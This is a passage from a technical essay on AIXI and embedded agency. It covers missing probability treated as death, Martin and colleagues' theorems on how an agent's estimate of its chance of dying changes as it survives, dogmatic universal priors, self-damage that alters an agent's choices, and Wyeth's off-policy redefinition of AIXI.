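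Normalisation makes Solomonoff's mixture harder to compute, but this is a weak objection to using the normalised version for planning. A program can approximate the original mixture from below but can't do so for the normalised version, which therefore falls outside the class of hypotheses it came from. But planning uses only the conditional probabilities of the next symbol, and Leike and Hutter place those at the same level of difficulty for both versions. In each case a program can converge on them, but not from below alone or from above alone.

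Filtering the mixture to keep only programs that produce infinite strings also eliminates the loss of probability. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that multiplying the filtered mixture by a constant then makes it a proper measure. This method doesn't carry over simply to agents. Suppose that, under some hypothesis, percepts continue while the agent chooses "work" and stop once it chooses "smash". If the agent chooses "work" for ever, the program writes percepts for ever, and the filter keeps it. If the agent chooses "work" and then "smash", the program writes only one percept, and the filter removes the program even from the prediction of that percept. The probability of the first percept would then depend on the second action, which breaks the chronological condition that AIXI needs to plan one cycle at a time.

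### Which variants have missing probability

Several variants of AIXI also use percept-only hypotheses, including MC-AIXI, an approximation that runs on real computers; AIXItl, Hutter's time-bounded version; agents that seek knowledge instead of reward; and Wyeth and Hutter's AIXI with a general utility function. They differ in whether any probability can go missing and in the value they assign to a finished history.

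| Agent | Missing probability | Worth of a history that ends |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with recursive value | Yes | The rewards received so far |
| AIXI with iterative value | Yes | Nothing |
| Normalised AIXI | None, unless every hypothesis falls silent | Does not arise |
| MC-AIXI with context-tree weighting | None | Does not arise |
| AIXItl | Yes, in the mixture that caps its estimates | Depends on the value function behind the cap |
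| Knowledge-seeking agents | Yes, unless normalised | No fixed worth; the loss alters the measure of knowledge |
| Utility-based AIXI | Yes | Whatever the designer specifies |

#### MC-AIXI

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presents the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. It plans by sampling possible futures up to a finite horizon and learns by context-tree weighting, which mixes all prediction suffix trees up to a fixed depth. Each tree predicts the next bit of a percept from the few bits before it.

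"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" defines an environment so that the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to 1, and proves that a mixture of such environments has the same property. The prior weights of the trees also sum to 1. MC-AIXI therefore has none of the semimeasure loss on which the defence of AIXI relies, and C1 is true of it without any dispute about interpretation.

MC-AIXI could avoid the anvil if it expected a dead screen with low rewards, but before its first accident it has little reason to expect one. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones in some context, a tree gives the next bit a probability of $(b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1)$ of being 1. In a context that has never occurred, this is 1/2. When the agent first considers "smash", trees that distinguish that action from others predict random bits, and trees that don't distinguish it predict the usual percepts. Neither kind predicts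 an endless run of zeros. The agent can learn about blackouts from experience. After nine zeros and no ones in a context, the probability of a 1 falls to 1/20, though it never reaches 0.

#### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl chooses among programs that are policies, each of which outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. To rule out overestimates, AIXItl accepts a program only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the program's estimates are valid. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* defines estimates as valid if they never exceed the program's true value under the universal mixture $\xi$.

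AIXI's missing probability thus carries over to AIXItl through the cap on these estimates. If $\xi$ has a loss of 0.99 after "smash" and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no valid program that smashes can give an estimate above 0.01. But valid programs can still underestimate the value of working. If working is worth 0.5 but the best working policy with a short enough proof gives an estimate of only 0.005, AIXItl would follow a program that smashes and gives an estimate of 0.01. Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXItl's convergence to AIXI depends on how strong its proof system is, so its caution about anvils depends on that too.

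Hutter's original paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, also considers an agent that plans with a mixture of time- and space-bounded environments. Whether such an agent has missing probability would depend on how the designer handles a program that runs out of time.

#### Knowledge-seeking agents

Knowledge-seeking agents ignore reward and explore. An entropy-seeking agent seeks percepts it finds hard to predict, and an information-seeking agent seeks percepts that will change the weights of its hypotheses. Yudkowsky's description of an agent that drops an anvil on its head "just to see what happens" fits them better than it fits AIXI.

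*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example in which knowledge-seeking agents may fail to seek knowledge if they leave the mixture unnormalised. A small calculation shows how. Suppose an agent looks one cycle ahead and scores each action by the entropy of the next percept, $-\sum_e \xi(e)\log_2 \xi(e)$. It has three deterministic hypotheses, with weights 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. After action $\alpha$, the first two predict percept 0 and the third predicts percept 1, so the entropy is about 0.47 bits. After action $\beta$, the first predicts percept 0 and the other two predict no percept.

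Only one percept can follow $\beta$, so the sum has a single term, $-0.4 \log_2 0.4$, or about 0.53 bits. It would be zero if that percept had probability 1. The agent chooses $\beta$ because probability is missing, and if missing probability means death, it accepts a 60% chance of dying.

Normalisation corrects this case, since percept 0 becomes certain after $\beta$ and its entropy falls to 0, but it makes the anvil case worse. Suppose 99.9% of the weight is on hypotheses that predict no percept after the smash, and the remaining 0.1% is split evenly between two percepts. After normalisation each percept has probability 1/2, and the smash scores one bit, more than $\alpha$. The agent drops the anvil because the hypotheses that still predict a percept disagree about which one comes next.

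#### AIXI with a general utility function

Wyeth and Hutter's utility-based AIXI keeps AIXI's hypotheses but lets the designer assign a utility to every history, finite or infinite, and so decide explicitly how good or bad each ending is. Setting the utility to the discounted sum of rewards received so far gives the recursive value function. The designer could also make some endings better than any continuation, such as those where the agent has finished its task. A worst-case rule could not reproduce that choice, because it would score a history that has ended by its worst continuation.

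The definition requires the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the distant future can change the utility only slightly. Without this condition there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter's example is an undiscounted environment that gives a reward of $1 - 1/t$ once, in the first cycle $t$ in which the agent takes a certain action. The agent should take the action eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more cycle.

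Continuity also rules out an absolute ban on dying. If every endless history had utility 1 and every history that ends had utility 0, an ending a million cycles from now would lower utility as much as one today, so the utility function would not be continuous. The designer can make the loss from an early death as large as the utility scale allows, but the loss has to shrink towards zero as death comes later.

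## What an agent that survives comes to believe about death

An agent can have hypotheses about its death and still give them the wrong weight. Martin and colleagues prove three theorems about how AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying changes as it survives. On the death reading, the estimate is the loss of AIXI's mixture, $L_\xi(h a_t)$, and the true chance is $L_\mu(h a_t)$. They call an environment safe if its loss is 0 after every history and action, and risky otherwise.

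### In a safe world

Theorem 9 shows that if $\mu$ is computable and safe, AIXI's estimate of its probability of death tends to 0 with $\mu$-probability 1, whatever sequence of actions it takes. The proof uses the convergence result for environments, by which $\xi$'s probability for each possible percept approaches $\mu$'s along the history. Since there are finitely many percepts, the sum of $\xi$'s probabilities approaches the sum of $\mu$'s, which is 1.

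A standard argument also limits how much AIXI can overestimate the danger over a whole life. In each cycle, the expected value under $\mu$ of $\ln(\mu/\xi)$ for the next percept is at least $-\ln(1-L_\xi)$, and so at least $L_\xi$. Over all cycles these expected values sum to at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, which is $K(\mu)\ln 2$. Therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[L_\xi(h a_t)\big] \;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

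If a safe world takes 1,000 bits to specify, the sum is at most 693. The average number of cycles in which AIXI puts its chance of death above 10% is then at most 6,931, however long it lives.

Like the convergence result behind it, the theorem covers only the actions the agent actually takes.

### Survival as evidence

Let $\mu$ be an environment in which AIXI can die. Applying Solomonoff normalisation to $\mu$ gives $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, an environment that predicts the same percepts in the same proportions, but in which percepts never stop. If $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ is in the agent's class, the weight of $\mu$ relative to $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ never rises (Theorem 10).

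To prove it, suppose the agent takes action $a_t$ after history $h$ and receives percept $e_t$. Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio of the two weights by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to $e_t$. Normalisation divides $\mu$'s probability by $1 - L_\mu(h a_t)$, so

$$\frac{w_\mu(h a_t e_t)}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(h a_t e_t)} \;=\; \frac{w_\mu(h)}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(h)} \cdot \frac{\mu(e_t \mid h a_t)}{\mu_{\text{norm}}(e_t \mid h a_t)} \;=\; \frac{w_\mu(h)}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(h)} \cdot \big(1 - L_\mu(h a_t)\big).$$

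The last factor is the chance of surviving the cycle. It is at most 1, so the ratio can't rise, and it falls whenever the agent survives a cycle that carried some risk of death. This holds whichever percept arrives. Only death would be evidence for $\mu$, and the agent can't update after it dies.

Suppose $\mu$ carries a 10% risk of death in every cycle, and the agent starts with odds of 1000 to 1 in favor of $\mu$ over its twin. After the agent survives $n$ cycles, the odds are $1000 \times 0.9^n$ to 1. They are even at $n = \ln 1000 / \ln(1/0.9) \approx 65.6$, so the agent favors the twin after surviving 66 cycles.

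| Cycles survived | Odds on the risky world | Agent's estimate of the risk per cycle | True chance of living this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 to 1 | 10.0% | 1 |
| 22 | 98 to 1 | 9.9% | 0.098 |
| 44 | 9.7 to 1 | 9.1% | 0.0097 |
| 66 | 0.95 to 1 | 4.9% | 0.00095 |
| 88 | 0.094 to 1 | 0.9% | 0.000094 |

The estimate barely moves for the first 44 cycles and then collapses.

The shift in belief is correct under the agent's own prior, although Martin and colleagues call the result counterintuitive. If a million such agents start in the risky world and a thousand in the safe one, matching the prior odds, about 955 of the million are still running after 66 cycles, along with all of the thousand. A survivor therefore has roughly even odds of being in either world. Only about one in a thousand agents in the risky world survive long enough to doubt the danger, whatever the size of the risk.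 At a 1% risk per cycle, an agent must survive 688 cycles to reach even odds, and its chance of doing so is again about one in a thousand.

AIXI's starting odds depend on program lengths. Adding a fixed instruction to rescale the output of a program for a computable $\mu$ gives a program for $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, so $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ needs a program that is longer by at most the length of that instruction. Odds of 1000 to 1 correspond to an instruction of about ten bits. At a 10% risk of death, the agent must survive between six and seven more times to offset each additional bit.

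### Histories that never end

Theorem 10 compares just two hypotheses, while Theorem 11 concerns AIXI's overall estimate of the probability of death. If $\mu$ is computable and risky, this estimate tends to 0 with $\mu$-probability 1 along any action sequence. The proof applies the convergence result to the twin $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which is a computable measure with no loss. Under $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, the expected squared differences between the predictions of $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ and $\xi$ sum to at most $K(\mu_{\text{norm}})\ln 2$. No history is more probable under $\mu$ than under $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, so the sum is finite under $\mu$ too.

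The problem with the last step is that, at a 10% risk per cycle, the history goes on forever with probability 0. Wyeth and Hutter's extension theorem turns $\mu$ into a distribution over finite and infinite histories, and here that distribution puts all the probability on finite ones. But the estimate can have a limit as $t \to \infty$ only on an infinite history. If "with $\mu$-probability 1" means that the histories on which the estimate tends to 0 have total probability 1, the convergence theorem is false here, since they have total probability 0. If it means that the infinite histories on which the estimate doesn't tend to 0 have total probability 0, the theorem is true, but so is the claim that the estimate tends to 1. The finite sum doesn't help, because under $\mu$ it counts only histories that are still running, so its terms shrink to 0 even if the agent learns nothing.

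In some risky worlds, the agent can live forever. If the risk of death is 1/4 in the first cycle, 1/16 in the second, 1/64 in the third and so on, it has about a 69% chance of doing so. The theorem is not vacuous here, but the true risk also tends to 0. This holds in general, because the probability of a history under $\mu$ is its probability under $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ times the product of the chances of surviving each cycle. If the risk along an infinite history does not tend to 0, that product is 0, and all such histories together have $\mu$-probability 0. So wherever the literal statement is not vacuous, AIXI's estimate ends up correct.

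Martin and colleagues want the stronger conclusion that the estimate goes to zero whatever the true risk. Their proof works if we replace $\mu$-probability with $\mu_{\text{norm}}$-probability. The theorem then applies to an agent that always receives another percept, with $\mu$'s percept probabilities rescaled to exclude death. The bound from the safe case holds for this agent, with $K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$ in place of $K(\mu)$. If $K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$ is 1,000 bits, the bound again allows up to 6,931 cycles with an estimate above 10%. An agent facing a 10% risk has about a $10^{-317}$ chance of living that long. The estimate may well fall sooner, but the bound doesn't guarantee this within any likely lifetime. Theorem 10 is more informative about an agent that will probably die, because it holds in every cycle.

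Martin and colleagues add that Theorem 11 relies on AIXI's universal prior and doesn't extend to AIξ in general. This is because a smaller class may not contain the twin. For example, if an AIξ has only two hypotheses, a 10% risk per cycle and a 5% risk, each survival shifts weight towards the second, so the estimate approaches 5% and never goes below it. Any mixture that gives the twin positive weight $w$ satisfies the same bound with $\ln(1/w)$ on the right, so the exact weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ aren't essential.

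### The cliff

Suppose action $a$ always brings the same percept $e$, and action $a'$ is a jump off a cliff, after which no percept ever arrives. Martin and colleagues use this environment to show that AIXI can keep a high estimate of the chance of death for an action it has never taken. An agent that never jumps has the history $aeaeae\ldots$, on which $\mu$ has no loss. A world where jumping is harmless predicts this history equally well. Any environment that returns a percept after the jump can serve as that world, but normalisation can't produce one because it would divide by zero there. So if the odds start at 3 to 1 that the jump is fatal, they are still 3 to 1 after a million cycles, and the agent's estimated chance of death is 0 for $a$ and 75% for $a'$.

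Martin and colleagues state that AIXI will never jump off the cliff, but their theorem shows this only for AIμ, which knows the cliff is fatal. AIXI must start with enough weight on that hypothesis. The perilous environment shows how an agent's choice can depend on the exact weight. There, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 and carries a 50% risk of death. Suppose an agent gives weight $q$ to this environment and $1-q$ to an otherwise identical one without death. Always playing 2 then has value $\tfrac{2}{3}q + 2(1-q)$, which exceeds the safe value of 1 when $q < 3/4$.

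At $q = 0.76$, the agent plays 1. It faces no risk, so $q$ stays at 0.76 and it plays 1 forever. At $q = 0.74$, it plays 2 and has a one-half chance of dying at once. If it survives, $q$ falls to 0.59, and it keeps playing 2 with growing confidence until it dies.

The agent has never smashed its hardware, just as it has never jumped, so Theorems 9 and 11 don't imply that $p$, the estimated chance of silence after the smash, tends to 0. Working safely for a long time doesn't change $p$ unless the hypotheses that predict different results from smashing also predict different results from working.

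However, ordinary dangers can change $p$. Suppose $\mu$ has a loss of 10% after "work" and 99% after "smash", its twin has no loss after either action, and the odds on $\mu$ against the twin again start at 1000 to 1. After the agent survives 66 cycles of work, $p$ has fallen from 99% to about 48%, though the agent has never touched the anvil.

If we add a third hypothesis, on which work is safe but smashing still has a 99% loss, it gains on $\mu$ as fast as the twin does, because both make the same predictions about work. In the long run, $p$ then depends on the prior weights of these two hypotheses. If the third is three bits longer than the twin, $p$ settles at 0.11, just above the 1/11 threshold at which the agent in the earlier anvil example refuses to smash. If it is four bits longer, $p$ settles at 0.058 and the agent smashes. Martin and colleagues remark that AIXI becomes sure it is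 immortal by taking risks and surviving, but this follows only for the kinds of risk it has survived.

More exploration would correct the agent's ignorance of death, but it could also destroy or incapacitate the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment the value of their behaviour approaches the best still available to them. They assume that the best value available in the true environment never approaches the maximum. Then for any event, with probability 1, such an agent either causes it or reaches a point after which it has no recognisable chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, which could mean a reward of 0 forever, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term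 for being unable to destroy itself. An agent caught in a trap still satisfies the definition of strong asymptotic optimality, because nothing it could do there would be better.

AIXI may not meet the same end. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, as Leike and Hutter report in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). AIXI tries an action only if its current weights make the action look worthwhile, so its choices depend on where those weights come from.

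### The choice of universal machine

The choice of universal machine changes Solomonoff's error bounds only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter show that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI's behaviour. Their main tool is a lemma about mixing. If a universal mixture $\xi$ is scaled down by a positive rational factor and any lower semicomputable environment is added with a share of the remaining weight, the result is another universal mixture, because every environment still has positive weight.

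They use the lemma to build what they call a dogmatic prior. Choose any computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that copies $\xi$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do, and pays 0 forever after the first departure. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi.$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict every percept equally well, so their posterior weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Departing from $\pi$ has value 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value under the mixture is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If following $\pi$ has value greater than $\varepsilon$ under $\xi$, AIXI follows $\pi$.

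Let $\pi$ be "always work" and $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. AIXI then won't smash its hardware as long as the value of working stays above 0.01. Now let $\pi$ be "work for 1,000 cycles, then smash". There are finitely many histories of that length, and $\pi$ has some positive value after each, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes AIXI work for 1,000 cycles and then smash its hardware. Both agents are AIXI, so a theorem that holds for every universal machine can't settle whether AIXI smashes its hardware. P4, the premise that hypotheses predicting low reward after the smash have too little weight to matter, is true for some machines and false for others.

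Leike and Hutter's punishment is an endless reward of 0, which has the same value as silence, so $\nu$ could fall silent instead. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI would then estimate at least a 99% chance of death for every action that $\pi$ rules out, for as long as it followed $\pi$. Theorem 9 would still hold for the actions the agent takes.

For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles, Leike and Hutter also build a machine on which the choice of action makes no difference. With two actions, each program on this machine starts with $m$ arbitrary bits that determine the cycles in which the machine swaps the actions before the environment receives them. Averaged over all strings of $m$ bits, every action sequence leads to the same predictions, so "work" and "smash" have equal value and the tie-breaking rule determines which one the agent takes. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural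 because even its shortest program is more than $m$ bits long.

AIXI's known optimality properties don't rule out bad universal machines. AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score only if the measure uses AIXI's own machine. If it uses another machine, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class of environments, including one that destroys the hardware in the first cycle.

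There is no agreed criterion for picking out a natural machine. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes the choice of machine as widely seen as a main challenge for Solomonoff's theory, and treats it as equivalent to choosing computable weights for the mixture. Averaging over machines doesn't avoid the problem. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a prior over all universal machines yields the same class of predictors as choosing a single machine, so the arbitrary choice becomes the choice of prior over machines.

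Wyeth, in his post *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, doesn't regard any of this as a defect. He thinks the choice of machine encodes some prior knowledge, and that it is reasonable not to explore what looks too risky. AIXI still learns to predict the results of its actions, so anyone can correct its mistakes by giving it a suitable interaction history. This remedy is limited for fatal actions, because a history can record a smash only if a percept follows it, and by Theorem 10 each such percept counts against the hypothesis that smashing ends the percepts. The history could still teach AIXI to expect a dead screen and no reward after a smash, which would be enough to deter it.

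## When damage changes the actions but percepts continue

An anvil can also damage only the machinery that produces actions, leaving the camera and the reward line working. Percepts then continue, so semimeasure-death doesn't apply. AIXI's expectations depend on P2, the premise that it plans as if its action channel were immortal.

### Silence, disconnection, distortion and altered choice

Suppose a robot has two buttons to press and takes a blow in cycle $k$. The percepts may stop (silence). The motors may stop responding to the computer (disconnection), or they may do something other than what the computer sent (distortion). The blow may instead change the calculation itself, so that the computer picks a different action from the one it would have picked when intact (altered choice).

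AIXI has percept-only hypotheses for silence, disconnection and distortion. Let $\nu$ be an environment that describes the undamaged robot correctly, let 0 be the motors' idle signal, and let $f$ be a computable rule that turns each action sent into the action carried out. For $t > k$, the damaged versions of $\nu$ are:

| Damage | Probability of percepts $e_{1:t}$ given actions $a_{1:t}$ |
|---|---|
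| Silence | $0$ |
| Disconnection | $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\Vert\, a_{1:k}\, 0 \ldots 0)$ |
| Distortion | $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\Vert\, a_{1:k}\, f(a_{k+1}) \ldots f(a_t))$ |

Each of these takes the agent's actions as input and returns probabilities for percepts. No percept depends on a later action, and adding some instructions to a program for $\nu$ is enough to compute any of them. Disconnection is the case of distortion where the rule turns every action into 0.

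P2 does no harm in these cases, because the hypothesis determines what the best action is worth after the damage. If $f$ swaps the two buttons, AIXI sends the opposite command and loses no reward. If $f$ turns every command into 0, all commands are worth the same, and AIXI expects whatever reward an idle robot gets.

The AIXI specialist who replied to Bensinger in full considered a case in which, after cycle 718, choosing one action has the effect of another. This is a different environment, and AIXI will hold that it chose the first action and saw the wrong arm move. The specialist concluded that AIXI's class of environments already covers any change to the chip that amounts to a computable transformation of the actions. But this assumes that the history still contains the action AIXI meant to take.

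In altered choice it may not. Suppose the blow replaces AIXI's policy $\pi$ with a damaged policy $\delta$, and the history records whatever $\delta$ picks as the agent's own free choice. Write $\pi(a_t \mid h)$ for the probability that $\pi$ picks $a_t$ after history $h$, and likewise for $\delta$. To get the probability of a percept given the action, divide the joint probability of the two by the probability of the action:

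$$\frac{\pi(a_t \mid h)\,\nu(e_t \mid h a_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid h)} \;=\; \nu(e_t \mid h a_t) \;=\; \frac{\delta(a_t \mid h)\,\nu(e_t \mid h a_t)}{\delta(a_t \mid h)}.$$

The agent's policy cancels out of the Bayesian update, so "the blow ruined the agent's judgement" and "the blow did nothing" are the same hypothesis about percepts, and no evidence can shift probability from one to the other.

AIXI has a stand-in that would lead to the right plan, an environment that ignores the agent's commands after the blow and behaves as if it had received $\delta$'s choices. But the actions recorded after the blow are $\delta$'s choices, so the stand-in and $\nu$ predict every percept equally well, and the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value.

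A commenter called V_V proposed a similar stand-in under Nate Soares's post *Failures of an embodied AIXI*. In V_V's version, the world ignores AIXI's output after a certain time, and a "successor" elsewhere in the world drives the motors instead. Another commenter replied that any such successor is computable and so can't be AIXI, though this matters less for a wrecked machine than for an upgraded one. The same commenter also made a stronger objection, that a model that predicts well after the modification doesn't help in deciding whether to undergo it. V_V agreed that the open question was whether induction could give such models enough weight in time, and suggested built-in self-preservation or a guardian for the early period.

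Cyan, who had argued at length with Bensinger that AIXI could learn any computable fact about its own hardware, gave way in the same thread. Cyan imagined a program containing a faithful physical simulation of the whole robot. The simulation carries events forward as far as the simulated robot's input wires. It never carries them through to the output wire, because AIXI supplies the next action from outside. In a later comment Cyan pictured a laser cutter slicing the simulated computer in half, with the voltage on its output wire still following AIXI's choice. (Cyan then wondered whether the formula might discard any action that disagreed with the simulated wire. It doesn't, because Hutter's environments take the action as given.)

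A model can directly represent changes to how the agent chooses actions only if the environment computes the agent. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed such a model, called space-time embedded intelligence. In its most extreme version, the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment machine's tape. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful account of intelligence.

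### The planning error

Suppose the better button gives a reward of 0.8 per cycle and the worse one 0.2, and each cycle's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous cycle's. In the present cycle only, the agent can instead hit its own computer with a hammer, for a reward of 1. The blow leaves the camera, the motors and the reward line intact, but from then on the computer always picks the worse button.

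AIXI's formula puts the best button in every later cycle, so it values the blow at

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82.$$

Leaving the hammer alone is worth 0.8, so AIXI takes the blow. What it gets is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28.$$

AIμ, which has no false beliefs about buttons or hammers, makes the same error of 0.54.

Greater patience doesn't help in this example, because the agent gives more weight to a future it predicts wrongly. With a discount factor of 0.99, it values the blow at 0.802 and still accepts it, although the blow really yields 0.208. Patience does help when the danger is that percepts stop, since a more patient agent then needs less evidence to avoid the anvil.

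AIXI can underestimate the harm from this kind of damage but never overestimate it. No policy earns more than the best policy in the same environment, so the value AIXI expects after altered choice is never lower than the value the damaged policy will earn. Soares wrote in a comment that an agent of this type "wouldn't pay a penny" to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting the code that does its induction. In the example, a shield against the hammer would save 0.54 in later rewards, but AIXI assigns it no value. Soares allowed that AIXI might learn to block cosmic rays if every bit-flip happened to bring lower rewards, but he called this a miraculous coincidence. Bensinger's claim that AIXI can't foresee corrupted memories concerns the same error.

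That fixed direction holds only if the computer affects the world through its actions alone. The main example in *Failures of an embodied AIXI* drops this condition. Two robots, Rob and Omega, meet in a small simulated world where robots can inspect each other's programs. Rob carries cargo worth \$1 and Omega carries cargo worth \$100. Omega will trade only if the first eight registers of Rob's machine contain a short program that plainly commits Rob to dropping its cargo. Changing the computation would therefore raise the reward, but AIXItl, running on Rob, controls only the output register. It can't choose that change, so no amount of training will get it the \$100.

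In *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, Cole Wyeth objects that such situations "seem to occur approximately never", and that a person would mostly fail too if their doctor would treat them only if a brain scan showed a certain pattern. That is a fair reply to a game about readable source code, but it doesn't address the hammer example, since machines do suffer damage that makes them choose badly.

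### What Wyeth redefines

On 29 August 2024 Wyeth published *Free Will and Dodging Anvils*, the post that came out of his disagreement with Hutter. It starts from a gap in AIXI's definition. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward from the first cycle onward. This definition leaves open what AIXI does after an off-policy history, one containing actions it would not have chosen, because the policy never reaches such a history and its behavior there can't affect its expected reward.

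The usual way to fill the gap is to accept the history, including the wrong actions, and maximise expected reward from there. Wyeth compares this to AIXI watching from an armchair while a friend plays a video game badly, then being handed the controller. The friend's mistakes are not evidence about the rules of the game. If engineers put electrodes into AIXI's hardware and make it act foolishly, AIXI afterwards treats those actions as if the friend had chosen them.

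Wyeth's alternative is to have the agent work out what it would have done. Fix a rule for breaking ties, so that AIXI's policy $\pi$ always picks one definite action. Then, from the percepts alone, compute the action AIXI would have taken in cycle 1, the action it would have taken in cycle 2 given that action and the first percept, and so on:

$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1}).$$

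The redefined agent, written $\pi_{\text{off}}$, acts on the recomputed history instead of the real one:

$$\pi_{\text{off}}(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}) = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1}).$$

This agent differs from AIXI only in recomputing the actions. Its hypotheses, weights and planning formula are unchanged. On histories that AIXI produces itself, the real and recomputed actions are the same, so the two agents behave identically. The recomputation doesn't make the agent harder to approximate in principle, although it multiplies the running time by roughly the number of cycles so far.

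The redefined agent ignores its real actions, which looks wasteful. Wyeth's remedy is to assume the agent can see itself act, for instance with a camera on its arm, so that its percepts include what it really did. He thinks people may be more like this agent than like ordinary AIXI. They see their hands move and hear themselves speak, and may reconstruct their decisions afterwards. He admits the comparison is far from rigorous.

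### What the agent can learn from a weak magnet

Suppose that engineers hold a weak magnet near the computer for a few cycles before the agent has access to a hammer. While the magnet is there, the computer presses the worse button regardless of what it calculates. When they take the magnet away, the computer works normally again.

The ordinary history records the magnet, the worse button and a reward of 0.2. The worse button always gives 0.2, so AIXI has learned nothing about magnets. The recomputed history records the magnet, the better button and a reward of 0.2. This can't happen on any hypothesis where the magnet makes no difference, so one such cycle eliminates all of those hypotheses. If the agent then tries the worse button with the magnet present and still receives 0.2, it can also rule out that the magnet merely swaps the buttons.

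Recomputing the actions turns an altered choice into a distortion of the selected action, which AIXI can represent. The specialist's argument about cycle 718 now holds, because the history contains the action AIXI's policy selects.

Whether the lesson extends to the hammer depends on weights again. Let $q$ be the weight on hypotheses where the hammer permanently does what the magnet did for a few cycles, and let the rest be on hypotheses where the hammer is harmless. The blow is then worth

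$$0.28\,q + 0.82\,(1-q) = 0.82 - 0.54\,q,$$

and the agent refuses it when $q > 1/27$. If just two programs survive the magnet, and the one that extends the damage to hammers is four bits longer than the other, $q$ is 1/17 and the agent leaves the hammer alone. If it is five bits longer, $q$ is 1/33 and the agent hits its computer.

Wyeth expects the extra length to be small, because a hypothesis that explains the magnet's effect through the physics of the chip already contains most of what it needs to predict that a heavier blow would interfere permanently. He doesn't calculate the length. But the agent is better off than ordinary AIXI, for which the magnet provides no evidence that interference matters at all.

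### The theorem and its limits

Wyeth also proves a result about the redefined agent. Let $f$ now be random if need be, giving a probability for each action $a'_i$ that reaches the world when the agent has chosen $a_i$. From the true environment $\mu$, build an environment that includes the interference:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}\, a_i\, e_{<i}).$$

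The theorem is that $\pi_{\text{off}}$, acting in $\mu$ with its actions corrupted by $f$, receives every string of percepts with the same probability as uncorrupted AIXI does in $\mu_f$. The two therefore earn the same expected reward.

The redefined agent's intended actions depend only on the percepts, so a given percept string determines a fixed string of intended actions, $a^*$. The probability of those percepts together with some string of corrupted actions is one term of the sum above, with $a^*$ in place of $a$. Summing over all corrupted strings gives $\mu_f(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a^*_{1:t})$, which is AIXI's probability of receiving those percepts in $\mu_f$. The argument fails for ordinary AIXI because its intended actions also depend on the corrupted ones in its history. If the agent can see its actions in the percepts, only one corrupted string fits any given percept string, and the sum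 has a single term.

Wyeth reads this as showing that the redefined agent deals with computable corruption optimally. "Optimally" here has to mean as well as AIXI would do in $\mu_f$, which may be far from the best possible there. In the hammer example with $q = 1/33$, the redefined agent and AIXI in $\mu_f$ would both take the blow and get 0.28, so the theorem holds even though both agents are ruined.

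The agent could also make the opposite mistake. If physics always computes what the robot does, the agent could conclude that its choices have no effect and that it is only watching. Wyeth replies that this passive hypothesis has to predict the robot's actions, which is hard because AIXI isn't computable. A hypothesis on which the choices do have effects takes the actions as input, so it doesn't have to predict them. If the passive hypothesis gives each observed action a probability of 0.9, it loses a factor of about 38,000 relative to the other hypothesis after 100 cycles. As Wyeth puts it, the agent "believes it has free will exactly when it has free will." The argument is weaker for a real machine, whose actions some program does compute. A passive hypothesis that included that program would be penalized once for the program's length and lose nothing afterwards. In *responses to all criticisms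 of aixi*, Wyeth adds that a hypothesis on which no action matters gives every action the same value, so it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses.

### What Wyeth concedes

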